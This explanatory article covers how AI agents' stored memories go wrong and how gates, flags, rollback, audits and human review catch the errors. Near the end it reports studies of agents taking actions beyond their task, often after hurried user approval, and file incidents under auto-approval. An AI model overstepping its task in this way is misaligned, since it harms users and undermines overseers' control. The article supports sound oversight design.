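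A gate can also check entries that have already passed an agent's own grading. In the lenient example at the start, 28% of those entries are wrong. A second check with the error rates of EDV's review would lower this share to about 5%, while one with ConsistencyGate's error rates in conversations would lower it only to 17% or 18%. Both estimates assume that the second check works as well on errors the grading missed as it does on other errors.

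It makes sense to run the quicker checks first. A source check is quick enough to run on every fact, and reviewers can compare a lesson with the rules before the agent spends time testing it. Full tests are worth the time for lessons that will affect many tasks. When a mistake could cause serious harm and no safe test exists, a person should approve the entry.

### The kettle lesson at the gate

The candidate lesson is "to cancel an order, switch to the desktop page". It may well pass a source check, because the agent did switch pages and then succeed in the episode. Five ratings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would average 0.76, above the threshold.

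Suppose the developer has a test copy of the shop and uses the default limits from FGSE. On eight unshipped orders with payments still processing, the agent cancels four without the lesson and six with it, because switching pages takes time and some payments clear in the meantime. This gain of 25 percentage points meets the first requirement. The agent also still succeeds on all 16 tasks it had completed before.

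The 16 refutation cases include orders that have already shipped. The agent correctly arranges a return for each of these orders without the lesson, but with it, the agent looks for a cancel button on the desktop page in four cases, finds none and gives up. Four failures in 16 is 25%, above the 5% limit, so the system does not store the lesson.

All four failures involve shipped orders, so the system narrows the lesson to unshipped orders with payments still processing. This version passes tests on new cases, but its explanation is still wrong. The tests measured only whether the lesson helps, which it does because switching pages makes the agent wait.

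To find the cause, the agent has to change one thing at a time:

| | Payment processing | Payment cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile page | Cancellation fails | Cancellation succeeds |
| Desktop page | Cancellation fails | Cancellation succeeds |

The page makes no difference, so the agent writes a new candidate lesson: "If the cancel button does not respond and the order has not shipped, wait until the payment clears and try again." On another set of test cases, the agent cancels all eight similar orders, and none of the refutation cases or earlier successes fail. The system stores the lesson for this shop only, with links to the original episode and the test results.

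Without a test copy of the shop, the agent could not have told whether the page or the wait caused the result. In that case, it should store only the episode, including the two minutes between the attempts, and leave out the lesson.

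## Repairing memory after an error is stored

Every gate lets some errors through, and a correct entry can become wrong later. If the shop redesigns its website, the kettle lesson may mislead the agent even though it passed every test. The memory system then has to limit the harm. The mildest repair is to keep the entry but instruct the agent to trust it less.

### Lowering the grade of suspect entries

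LUCID, a method from Asadolahi and colleagues, does this for the agent that answers the 1,534 database questions in BIRD. LUCID changes only the grades that the agent sees next to its past queries. The software runs each query twice and marks the entry as wrong if it finds any of these signs:

- The query fails, takes longer than 30 seconds, or gives different results on the two runs.
- The query returns nothing, or only empty values, for a question that expects an answer.
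- The query filters on a name or similar text that is absent from the question.

The last sign can reveal a value the agent copied from an old entry, as when a query about schools in Oakland still filters on Fresno. It may also flag a correct query, for example when the question mentions California and the database stores "CA". None of the checks needs the correct answer or an extra model call.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
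|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The two runs used different random seeds, so the questions came in different orders. LUCID's lead over self-graded memory was 1.9 points in the first run (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). The gain is probably real, but two runs are too few to show how much it depends on question order. The experiment also did not test an agent that used the same warning signs to retry a bad query immediately, which might have been a better use of them.

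LUCID flagged 649 entries across three memory stores, and 90% of them were wrong, compared with about 46% of all entries. The 46% matches the failure rate over all questions, whereas 42% of the entries the agent trusted were wrong, so the 649 probably include queries that the agent had already marked as wrong, and flagging those changes nothing. The agent can easily notice some errors itself, such as crashed queries, so the flags may be less precise among the entries it trusted, where catching mistakes matters most.

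### When flags do more good than harm

Let ρ be the precision of the flags, g the average gain from demoting a wrong entry, and h the average loss from demoting a good one. The expected effect of a flag is

ρg − (1 − ρ)h.

This is positive when ρ(g + h) > h, or

ρ > h / (g + h).

If the gain g and the loss h are equal, flags have to be right more than half the time. If g = 1 and h = 3, they have to be right more than 75% of the time. Flags with 90% precision then gain 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, while flags with 70% precision lose 0.2. The loss can be three times the gain when a good entry is the only one that shows how to combine two tables.

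Asadolahi and colleagues compare LUCID's precision with a 50% threshold, which assumes that demoting a wrong entry helps as much as demoting a good one hurts, but they did not measure either effect. At 90% precision, demotion helps overall as long as the harm from demoting a good entry is less than nine times the benefit of demoting a wrong one.

The condition does not depend on the share of errors that a detector catches, because missing a wrong entry leaves the store as it was, while flagging a good one makes it worse. Suppose a store has 100 wrong and 100 good entries, again with g = 1 and h = 3. A detector that flags 20 wrong entries and 2 good ones gains 20 − 6 = 14. One that flags 90 wrong entries and 40 good ones has a net result of 90 − 120 = −30, because its precision is only 69%.

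Catching more errors is still worthwhile if precision stays high, because the agent can copy missed errors into new entries, as in the fixed-point model. Asadolahi and colleagues describe LUCID's catch rate as low but don't give a figure. If each of the three stores held all 1,534 questions, LUCID caught a little over a quarter of the wrong entries.

They also tested whether it matters which entries the system demotes. Among Haiku's factual answers, the verifier with evidence had demoted only wrong entries. When they instead demoted the same number at random, about 13 of the 15 correct entries were among them, and the grades then matched the truth less closely than before.

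Rescaling every grade to allow for a lenient judge does not solve the problem. If a right and a wrong entry both have a grade of 1, any formula that uses only the grade gives them the same new grade. The agent may then trust its memory less, but it loses confidence in right and wrong entries alike. When the grades differ, a formula that preserves their order leaves the same entries at the top. On a set of 50 factual answers, the rank correlation between grades and truth was −0.08, and standard rescaling methods left it unchanged. Even formulas fitted to the correct answers raised it only to 0.08 and 0.10.

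### Checking the evidence before following a lesson

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, give the agent a way to find out what is wrong with a memory entry, which a low grade does not show. They first examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without it. A language model judged that following a stored lesson had led to the failure in 52% of cases, most often because the lesson was wrong. One such lesson was that a lamp task is finished once the object is beside the lit lamp, although the run it came from showed otherwise.

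The WikiTrace system stores three kinds of linked documents. A short lesson explains what to do and when, and records whether the run it came from succeeded. It links to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, which links to the full record of the run. The system writes at most three lessons per run and never edits or merges them, so lessons may contradict one another.

Before a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. Its instructions are to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and to look at the records whenever an action fails.

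Lee and colleagues tested this on eight task sets from five benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. They also measured how often the agent failed tasks it had solved without memory in at least two of three earlier attempts.

| Agent | Average score | Previously solved tasks that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (new attempts) |
| Lessons without their sources | 87.0 | 6.5% |
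| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

WikiTrace scored highest on all eight sets and cost 17% more per task than using the lessons alone. The evidence was most useful after something had gone wrong. The agent scored 10.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone when a failed action, an unexpected obstacle or a doubt about a lesson led it to open a source, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong.

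The sources may not explain the whole improvement. The agent given only lessons also lacked the instruction to check them, and WikiTrace scored higher even in runs where it opened no source. In those runs it reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons, so the instruction may have made WikiTrace more selective.

WikiTrace also had reliable information about whether each training run had succeeded, which a deployed agent often lacks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a link "does not verify the insight". Rereading the kettle episode, for example, would give the agent reason to doubt the lesson about the desktop page, but would not reveal the real cause. If a judge had wrongly passed the episode, the agent might reread the record and make the same mistake.

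### How GitHub Copilot checks its memories

A deployed system can check a memory against the current state of the world as well as against an old episode. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes such a system for GitHub's coding assistant. Each memory about a software project cites particular lines of code.

In GitHub's example, Copilot notices the same version number in three files and stores the fact that the three must match, with a citation for each. Before using the memory, the agent reads the cited lines in the current version of the code. If they contradict the memory or no longer exist, its instructions encourage it to store a corrected version. If they support the memory and the memory is useful, it stores the memory again with a new date.

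GitHub considered a separate service to regularly clean up the whole memory, but chose to check entries on use because this was simpler and cheaper. Checking on use also suits code that exists in several versions at once, since a convention may hold in only some versions.

To test the checks, GitHub planted memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines. It reports that the agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case, but doesn't say how many cases it ran. These errors were fairly easy to detect. A harder test would plant memories that cite the right lines but state a wrong conclusion. Even in the version example, the code shows that the three numbers match today, but not that they must always match.

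In a randomised comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. For code review, positive feedback rose from 75% to 77% with memory. GitHub did not test a version that skipped the citation checks, so these results support the memory system as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the checks.

According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses only facts that pass the check. For a user's personal preferences, which have no code to confirm them, Copilot relies on its "best judgment". It deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, and may restart that period when it validates and uses an entry. Xiong and colleagues' experiments used a similar rule, which removed rarely retrieved entries. Both rules can keep a wrong entry that is used often. Repository owners can also delete entries themselves. GitHub turned the feature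 on by default for individual subscribers in March, while it was still a public preview, according to the company's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a wrong lesson does not prevent the error from recurring, because memory still contains the episodes that the lesson shaped and later lessons drawn from those episodes. Wang and colleagues call these later lessons the wrong lesson's descendants.

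Research on deleting private information shows how a single entry can spread. In an experiment in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Because such systems show the model older memories while it writes new ones, a detail can pass from one summary to the next. Software may also keep copies, as in version 2.2.1 of mem0, a memory system for agents, which puts the old text of a deleted memory in a history table. Keeping the old text is a problem for privacy, but it is useful for repairing mistakes as long as the agent cannot retrieve it.

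Searching for similar text does not find every entry derived from an error. *MemCut* (2026) tests whether a deleted fact can still be worked out from what remains. In 12 of 16 configurations, facts that followed from a chain of relations survived the clean-up most often. For example, deleting "Alice works for Norvik" may leave "Alice reports to Ben" and "Ben runs sales at Norvik", neither of which closely resembles the deleted sentence. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) therefore defines deletion as removing the matching content and everything derived from it, which requires a record of where each entry came from.

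Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, use such a record to repair the descendants:

1. The system follows the recorded links from the faulty entry to everything that it helped to produce.
2. It withdraws all of these entries before repairing any, so the agent cannot act on them in the meantime.
3. It chooses which entries are worth rebuilding and writes new versions from material that is still valid.
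4. It returns a new version to memory only if it passes a check and any repaired entries it depends on have passed too.

After a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries available, while MemoRepair left none. Zhao and colleagues point out that this result follows from MemoRepair's design, as long as the record of which entries each source influenced is complete.

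After deletions on ToolBench, a benchmark for using software tools, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the withdrawn entries it considered for repair. Trying to repair every entry would have restored 24.6%, but MemoRepair did only 61% as much repair work. When it had a corrected source to work from, it restored 45.1%. The paper's task score is based on counts of missing and outdated entries, so it does not show whether agents completed more tasks after the repair.

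### What the store must record

A memory store can trace descendants only if it saves the links while the agent works. Wang and colleagues' definitions, together with those in *MemShift* (2026), suggest the following records:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A permanent identifier for each lesson, and a new one after every rewrite or merge | Telling the faulty version from earlier and later ones |
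| The lessons in the agent's context during each episode | Finding the episodes that a lesson may have influenced |
| The episodes and older lessons used to write each new lesson | Finding the lesson's descendants |
| How many events each source contained at the time | Detecting that a source has changed since |
| The version of any definition used, and the model or program that wrote the entry | Finding the entries affected by a new definition or a faulty writer |

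If a company changes its definition of a "regular customer" from someone with five orders to someone with ten, every entry that applied the old number needs checking, even though none of the orders has changed.

The links have to survive deletion and summarising. If a model merges the kettle and magazine episodes into one procedure without listing both as sources, nobody can later trace which parts came from the kettle episode. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that systems that summarise this way have already destroyed the links needed for thorough deletion.

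Suppose the agent had stored the lesson about the desktop page, seen it during 40 later episodes, and used 12 of them to write a second lesson to open the desktop page before changing any order. The records would link the first lesson to the 40 episodes, and 12 of those to the second lesson. The system could withdraw both lessons and keep the 40 episodes as history, but exclude them when it next writes a lesson about cancellations.

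These links record only which lessons an agent saw, and it may not have followed them all. This matters most in systems like WikiTrace, which put every lesson in every prompt, so every later episode counts as exposed to every earlier lesson. Lee and colleagues ask the agent to name the lessons it used, which narrows the search. But the agent may leave out a lesson that influenced it, so these reports are more useful for choosing which lessons to inspect first than for ruling out the others.

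### Returning to an earlier version

Rolling back the whole memory works even without these links. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a complete copy of the memory after every change, along with a log of the changes. To undo a mistake, the system moves a pointer from the current version to an older one, and the agent can then read only that older version. A user can ask for a rollback in ordinary language, and the system looks for the version whose description fits the request.

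Copying the whole memory takes more storage, but it restores related entries together. Google's Vertex AI keeps a separate history for each memory, so restoring one entry's old wording does not change later entries based on it. Neither approach reverses what the agent has done outside its memory, and Su and colleagues do not try to undo effects in outside services, such as a cancelled order.

A full rollback also discards good entries. If the agent has added 500 entries since the mistake and only 20 derive from it, the rollback deletes the other 480 as well. When the mistake is still causing harm, a developer can roll back first and then restore the unaffected entries from the log.

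### Which drop in performance should trigger a rollback

The overall success rate can hide memory errors, because a memory update can fix some tasks while breaking others. If an update fixes ten tasks and breaks eight, the success rate still rises. A developer can detect the broken tasks by tracking those the agent could already do, as Lee and colleagues did. Their agent without memory failed 9.7% of such tasks when it tried them again, so some failures are normal.

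With 100 such tasks, each with a trustworthy check, and a normal failure rate of 9.7%, chance alone would produce 16 or more failures in about 3% of tests. A developer who tests weekly and uses 16 as the limit would have one or two false alarms a year. A limit of 18 would reduce false alarms to about one every two or three years, but would miss more real declines. The normal failure rate differs between agents, so each developer has to measure it by repeating the tasks with the memory frozen.

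Failures can also increase because the model or a website has changed. Before rolling back, the developer should run the same tasks with both the current memory and the last version known to work. Suppose the current memory fails 14 tasks that the older one solves, and solves 4 that the older one fails. If the two were equally good, the current memory would do this badly or worse only about 1.5% of the time, so this result is a good reason to roll back. If both fail equally often, the memory is probably not the cause. The developer should use the same older version for comparison each week, because comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline.

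The developer can find the change that caused the drop by testing the version halfway between the last good one and the current one, then repeating this within the half where the drop occurred. With 64 versions this takes six rounds, although detecting a small drop requires several runs per round.

Operators should respond to serious harm without waiting for a statistical test. A single unauthorised refund is enough reason to withdraw the memory entry that led to it. If the records do not show which entry that was, the safest course is to restore the last version of the memory from before the problem began while someone investigates.

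## What human reviewers should check, and when

A person who traces an unauthorised refund to a stored lesson provides an outside judgment that the agent lacked when it wrote the lesson. Zhang and Li's benchmarks came with the right answers, but they write that a deployed system would have to estimate its share of wrong entries through audits or human review. People can label only a limited number of entries, so a developer has to choose which ones they review.

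### Four ways to use reviewers' time

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 episodes, gets 320 wrong, and grades all 1,000 with the lenient signal from earlier examples (s = 0.90, ℓ = 0.76). The signal passes 855 episodes, of which 243 are wrong, and rejects 145, of which 68 are right. A reviewer needs five minutes per episode, and we assume for now that they make no mistakes.

| Design | Episodes reviewed | Time | Wrong entries left in the store |
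|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every write | 855 | 71 hours | 0 |
| Review only what the signal flags | 145 | 12 hours | 243 |
| Audit a random sample of stored entries | 100 | 8 hours | About 215 |
| Have an expert look for bad entries | Varies | Varies | Mostly those that look plausible |

Approving every write removes the most errors, but the amount of reviewing grows with every task the agent does. Reviewing the flagged episodes recovers 68 good ones that the agent would have lost, but leaves every stored mistake in place. Some systems, such as LUCID, also flag entries already in the store, and reviewing those does remove errors. It still misses errors that have no warning sign, and Asadolahi and colleagues acknowledge that there are many.

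A random audit removes few errors, but it lets reviewers estimate how many the memory store contains. An expert browsing the store can recognize and delete a false statement about the refund policy, but will probably miss a database query that answers a slightly different question from the one asked. Experts can save time by starting with the entries the agent retrieves most, since Xiong and colleagues found that the rest usually contribute little.

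### Why flagged entries cannot reveal the false-pass rate

To calculate the false-pass rate ℓ, a reviewer needs to know how many wrong episodes passed. Someone who opens only the 145 rejected episodes finds 77 wrong ones but learns nothing about the 855 that passed. ℓ could then be anywhere from 0, if none of those 855 is wrong, to 92% (855/932), if all of them are.

A low number of flags therefore doesn't show that an agent makes few errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge for agents that handle customers' transactions, and found that the judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true error rate unless people have independently labelled some episodes.

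A random sample of all episodes includes passed and rejected ones in their true proportions. To make this possible, the system must keep rejected episodes until the audit is over. If labels are scarce, reviewers can sample passed and rejected episodes at different rates, as long as they weight the results to correct for the difference.

### Working an audit

A random 200 of the 1,000 episodes would look roughly like this:

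| | Signal passed | Signal rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 122 | 14 | 136 |
| Wrong | 49 | 15 | 64 |
| Total | 171 | 29 | 200 |

The true-pass rate is 122/136, or 0.90. The false-pass rate is 49/64, or 0.77, close to the actual 0.76.

These two rates make it possible to estimate the agent's success in a later month from the pass rate alone. If θ is the share of episodes that are right, the signal passes

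P = θs + (1 − θ)ℓ.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (P − ℓ) / (s − ℓ).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. With a pass rate of 0.855, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90,

θ = (0.855 − 0.76) / (0.90 − 0.76) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68.

An agent that appears to succeed 85.5% of the time actually succeeds 68% of the time. But the result depends heavily on ℓ, because s − ℓ is only 0.14:

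| Estimate of ℓ | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78% |
| 0.74 | 72% |
| 0.76 | 68% |
| 0.78 | 63% |
| 0.80 | 55% |
| 0.84 | 25% |

Near the correct values, an error of one percentage point in ℓ moves the corrected estimate by about 2.3 points. The same error in s moves it by about 4.9 points, because more of the episodes are right than wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns more generally that the correction becomes unstable when s − ℓ is small.

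The audit of 200 is too small for this signal. It contains only 64 wrong episodes, so ℓ is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and s by about 5. Even if the pass rate is known exactly, these errors leave the corrected success rate uncertain by about 34 points either way. Labelling a new random sample of 200 and counting the right ones would estimate the success rate to within about 6.5 points. With a strict signal (ℓ = 0.10), the original 200 labels would be enough to correct a later pass rate to within about 5 points. The correction therefore saves labels when the signal is good, but when the signal is lenient it is better to label a fresh sample.

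Published evaluations have also had too few labels to correct their results reliably. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate for a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected results were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 labelled answers per condition were not enough for a precise corrected figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. An auditor should report this interval with the estimate.

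The correction also assumes that ℓ and s have stayed the same since the audit. The judge in the recommender study made errors on 2.3% of labelled items from the film catalogue but on 21.8% of those from Amazon, so rates from one kind of task may not apply to another. Developers should measure ℓ and s again after changing the model, the judge's instructions or the mix of tasks. They can't rely on the pass rate to reveal a problem, because this signal's pass rate would drop by only two points if the agent's success fell from 68% to 54%.

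### Early and late labels

How much a correct label helps also depends on when it arrives. Chen and colleagues tested this in their append-only experiment, again with nine of the ten starting records false. Over 150 steps, they added 15 records they knew to be true, varying only the timing between arms. Each arm had 15 runs, three with each of five models.

| When the true records arrived | Runs that ended mostly false |
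|---|---|
| In the first 15 steps | 20% |
| Evenly over the 150 steps | 33% |
| In the last 15 steps | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Late records barely helped. With them, 40% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 47% with no records, a difference of one run. When the researchers tripled the budget to 45 records, 7% of runs ended mostly false with early records and 47% with late ones, the same as with none.

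The size of the store explains much of this. Adding fifteen true records to the ten original ones, of which nine are false, would cut the false share from 90% to 36% (9 of 25). Adding fifteen to a store of 160 records that is also 90% false would cut it only to 82% (144 of 175). Early records also influence more of the model's later answers, which then become records themselves.

The percentages are unreliable because there were so few runs. When Chen and colleagues accidentally ran the experiment twice, two of the rates changed by one run. The 47% baseline was also unusually low, since 79% of their 220 main runs ended mostly false. The ranking by timing is more reliable. They repeated the comparison with 45, 75 and 120 true records and 220 runs per arm, and early records left the smallest false share every time, while late records left the largest.

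The experiment only resembles human review, because the added records were always true and nobody could delete a false one. In an ordinary memory store, a reviewer can still remove a bad entry after six months, although by then the agent may have based other lessons on it. The software also picked records at random. If it ranked them by similarity instead, a true record might go unread even if it was added early.

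It makes sense to concentrate review on new memories. A team might check every entry from an agent's first 50 episodes with a new tool, customer or database, then check only a small random sample. It should keep sampling because correct entries can become wrong later.

### How reliable the reviewers are

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Evidence on people who supervise agents suggests that they do, although it concerns approving actions rather than checking memory entries.

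Software practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. Perplexity and Anthropic both identify it as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The same document cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, so some of them may have changed how they supervise rather than supervising less.

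In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in one condition wrote rules for what an agent could do without asking. Agents in that condition carried out 148 actions that exceeded their task, and participants had approved 133 of them when prompted, so most of the failures happened after a person had been asked. The 148 exclude actions that participants blocked, so these figures don't give an approval rate. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 only told the agent to ask again later.

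Reviewers also fail when they can't see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents handled files, and user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but gives no information about the script's code. Similarly, a one-line lesson such as "To cancel an order, switch to the desktop page" sounds harmless to a reviewer who hasn't read the episode it came from.

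*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people about everything can therefore be less safe than asking selectively. In the example, a hurried reviewer who reads all 855 entries but catches only one error in five removes about 49 of the 243 wrong entries. A careful reviewer who reads a random 200 and catches nine errors in ten removes about 51, in less than a quarter of the time.

A review form should show the task, the relevant part of the episode and any outside evidence, such as the order's current status. The reviewer should judge separately whether the episode succeeded, which measures the signal, and whether the lesson follows from it, which measures the memory writer. To judge the lesson, the reviewer should look for another explanation of the success and for cases in which the lesson would fail. Someone who knows how the shop processes payments might spot the real cause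 of the kettle cancellation straight away.

Reviewers should give their answer before the form shows them the agent's own grade. The labelling form in the recommender study displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases people towards agreeing with it. In an audit of memory, the same bias would make ℓ look lower than it is, because reviewers would accept some of the wrong episodes that the signal accepted.

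Developers can test human reviewers the same way they test any other checker. They can add entries they know are wrong to the review queue, while keeping those entries out of the live memory, and count how many the reviewers approve. They can also have two people label some of the same entries independently. If the two often disagree about whether an episode succeeded, the task probably needs a clearer definition of success before anyone calculates an error rate.

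### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Most shopping and coding agents are not in this category.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require a person to approve every output. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

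Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations ("feedback loops"). This risk closely resembles memory pollution. The article does not specify whether an agent with fixed weights and a growing memory "continues to learn", but such an agent's outputs can also become its inputs, so a cautious provider would assume that the rule covers it.

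The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Which updates need a person

The Act leaves providers to decide how much review each memory update needs. They should base the decision on how good the signal behind the update is, how many people and tasks the update will affect, and whether deleting it later would undo any harm it caused.

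| Signal | Reach | Harm reversible? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, with few wrong entries expected | One user or project | Yes | Automatic, with an occasional random check |
| Measured, with few wrong entries expected | Many users or projects | Yes | Automatic, with a regular random audit |
| Lenient or unmeasured | One user or project | Yes | Provisional, with a regular random audit |
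| Lenient or unmeasured | Many users or projects | Yes | Approval before use |
| Any | Any | No | Approval before use |

If a reliable test confirms that a music service returns playlists one page at a time, a note saying so can go into the agent's memory automatically. A lesson about how one customer likes reports written can be saved provisionally, because the customer will probably complain if it is wrong. A lesson about when to grant refunds or change access rights needs a reviewer's approval even if it passed every test, because deleting the lesson later will not recover money already refunded. An entry also needs a new decision when it will be used more widely, for instance when a company copies one team's notes into a memory that every team uses.

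Developers should be prepared to stop automatic storage if an audit finds too many wrong entries. Suppose a developer accepts an error rate of 5%, and reviewers check 60 random entries of one type. If the true rate were 5%, they would find seven or more wrong entries only about 3% of the time. Finding seven is a good reason to require approval for that type of entry until someone has fixed the feedback signal.

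Approval works only if the queue stays short enough for reviewers to read properly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan instead of a prompt at each step. A memory system could similarly present a week's changes on one topic together. If the queue still grows faster than reviewers can read it, the unread entries should stay out of the memory.
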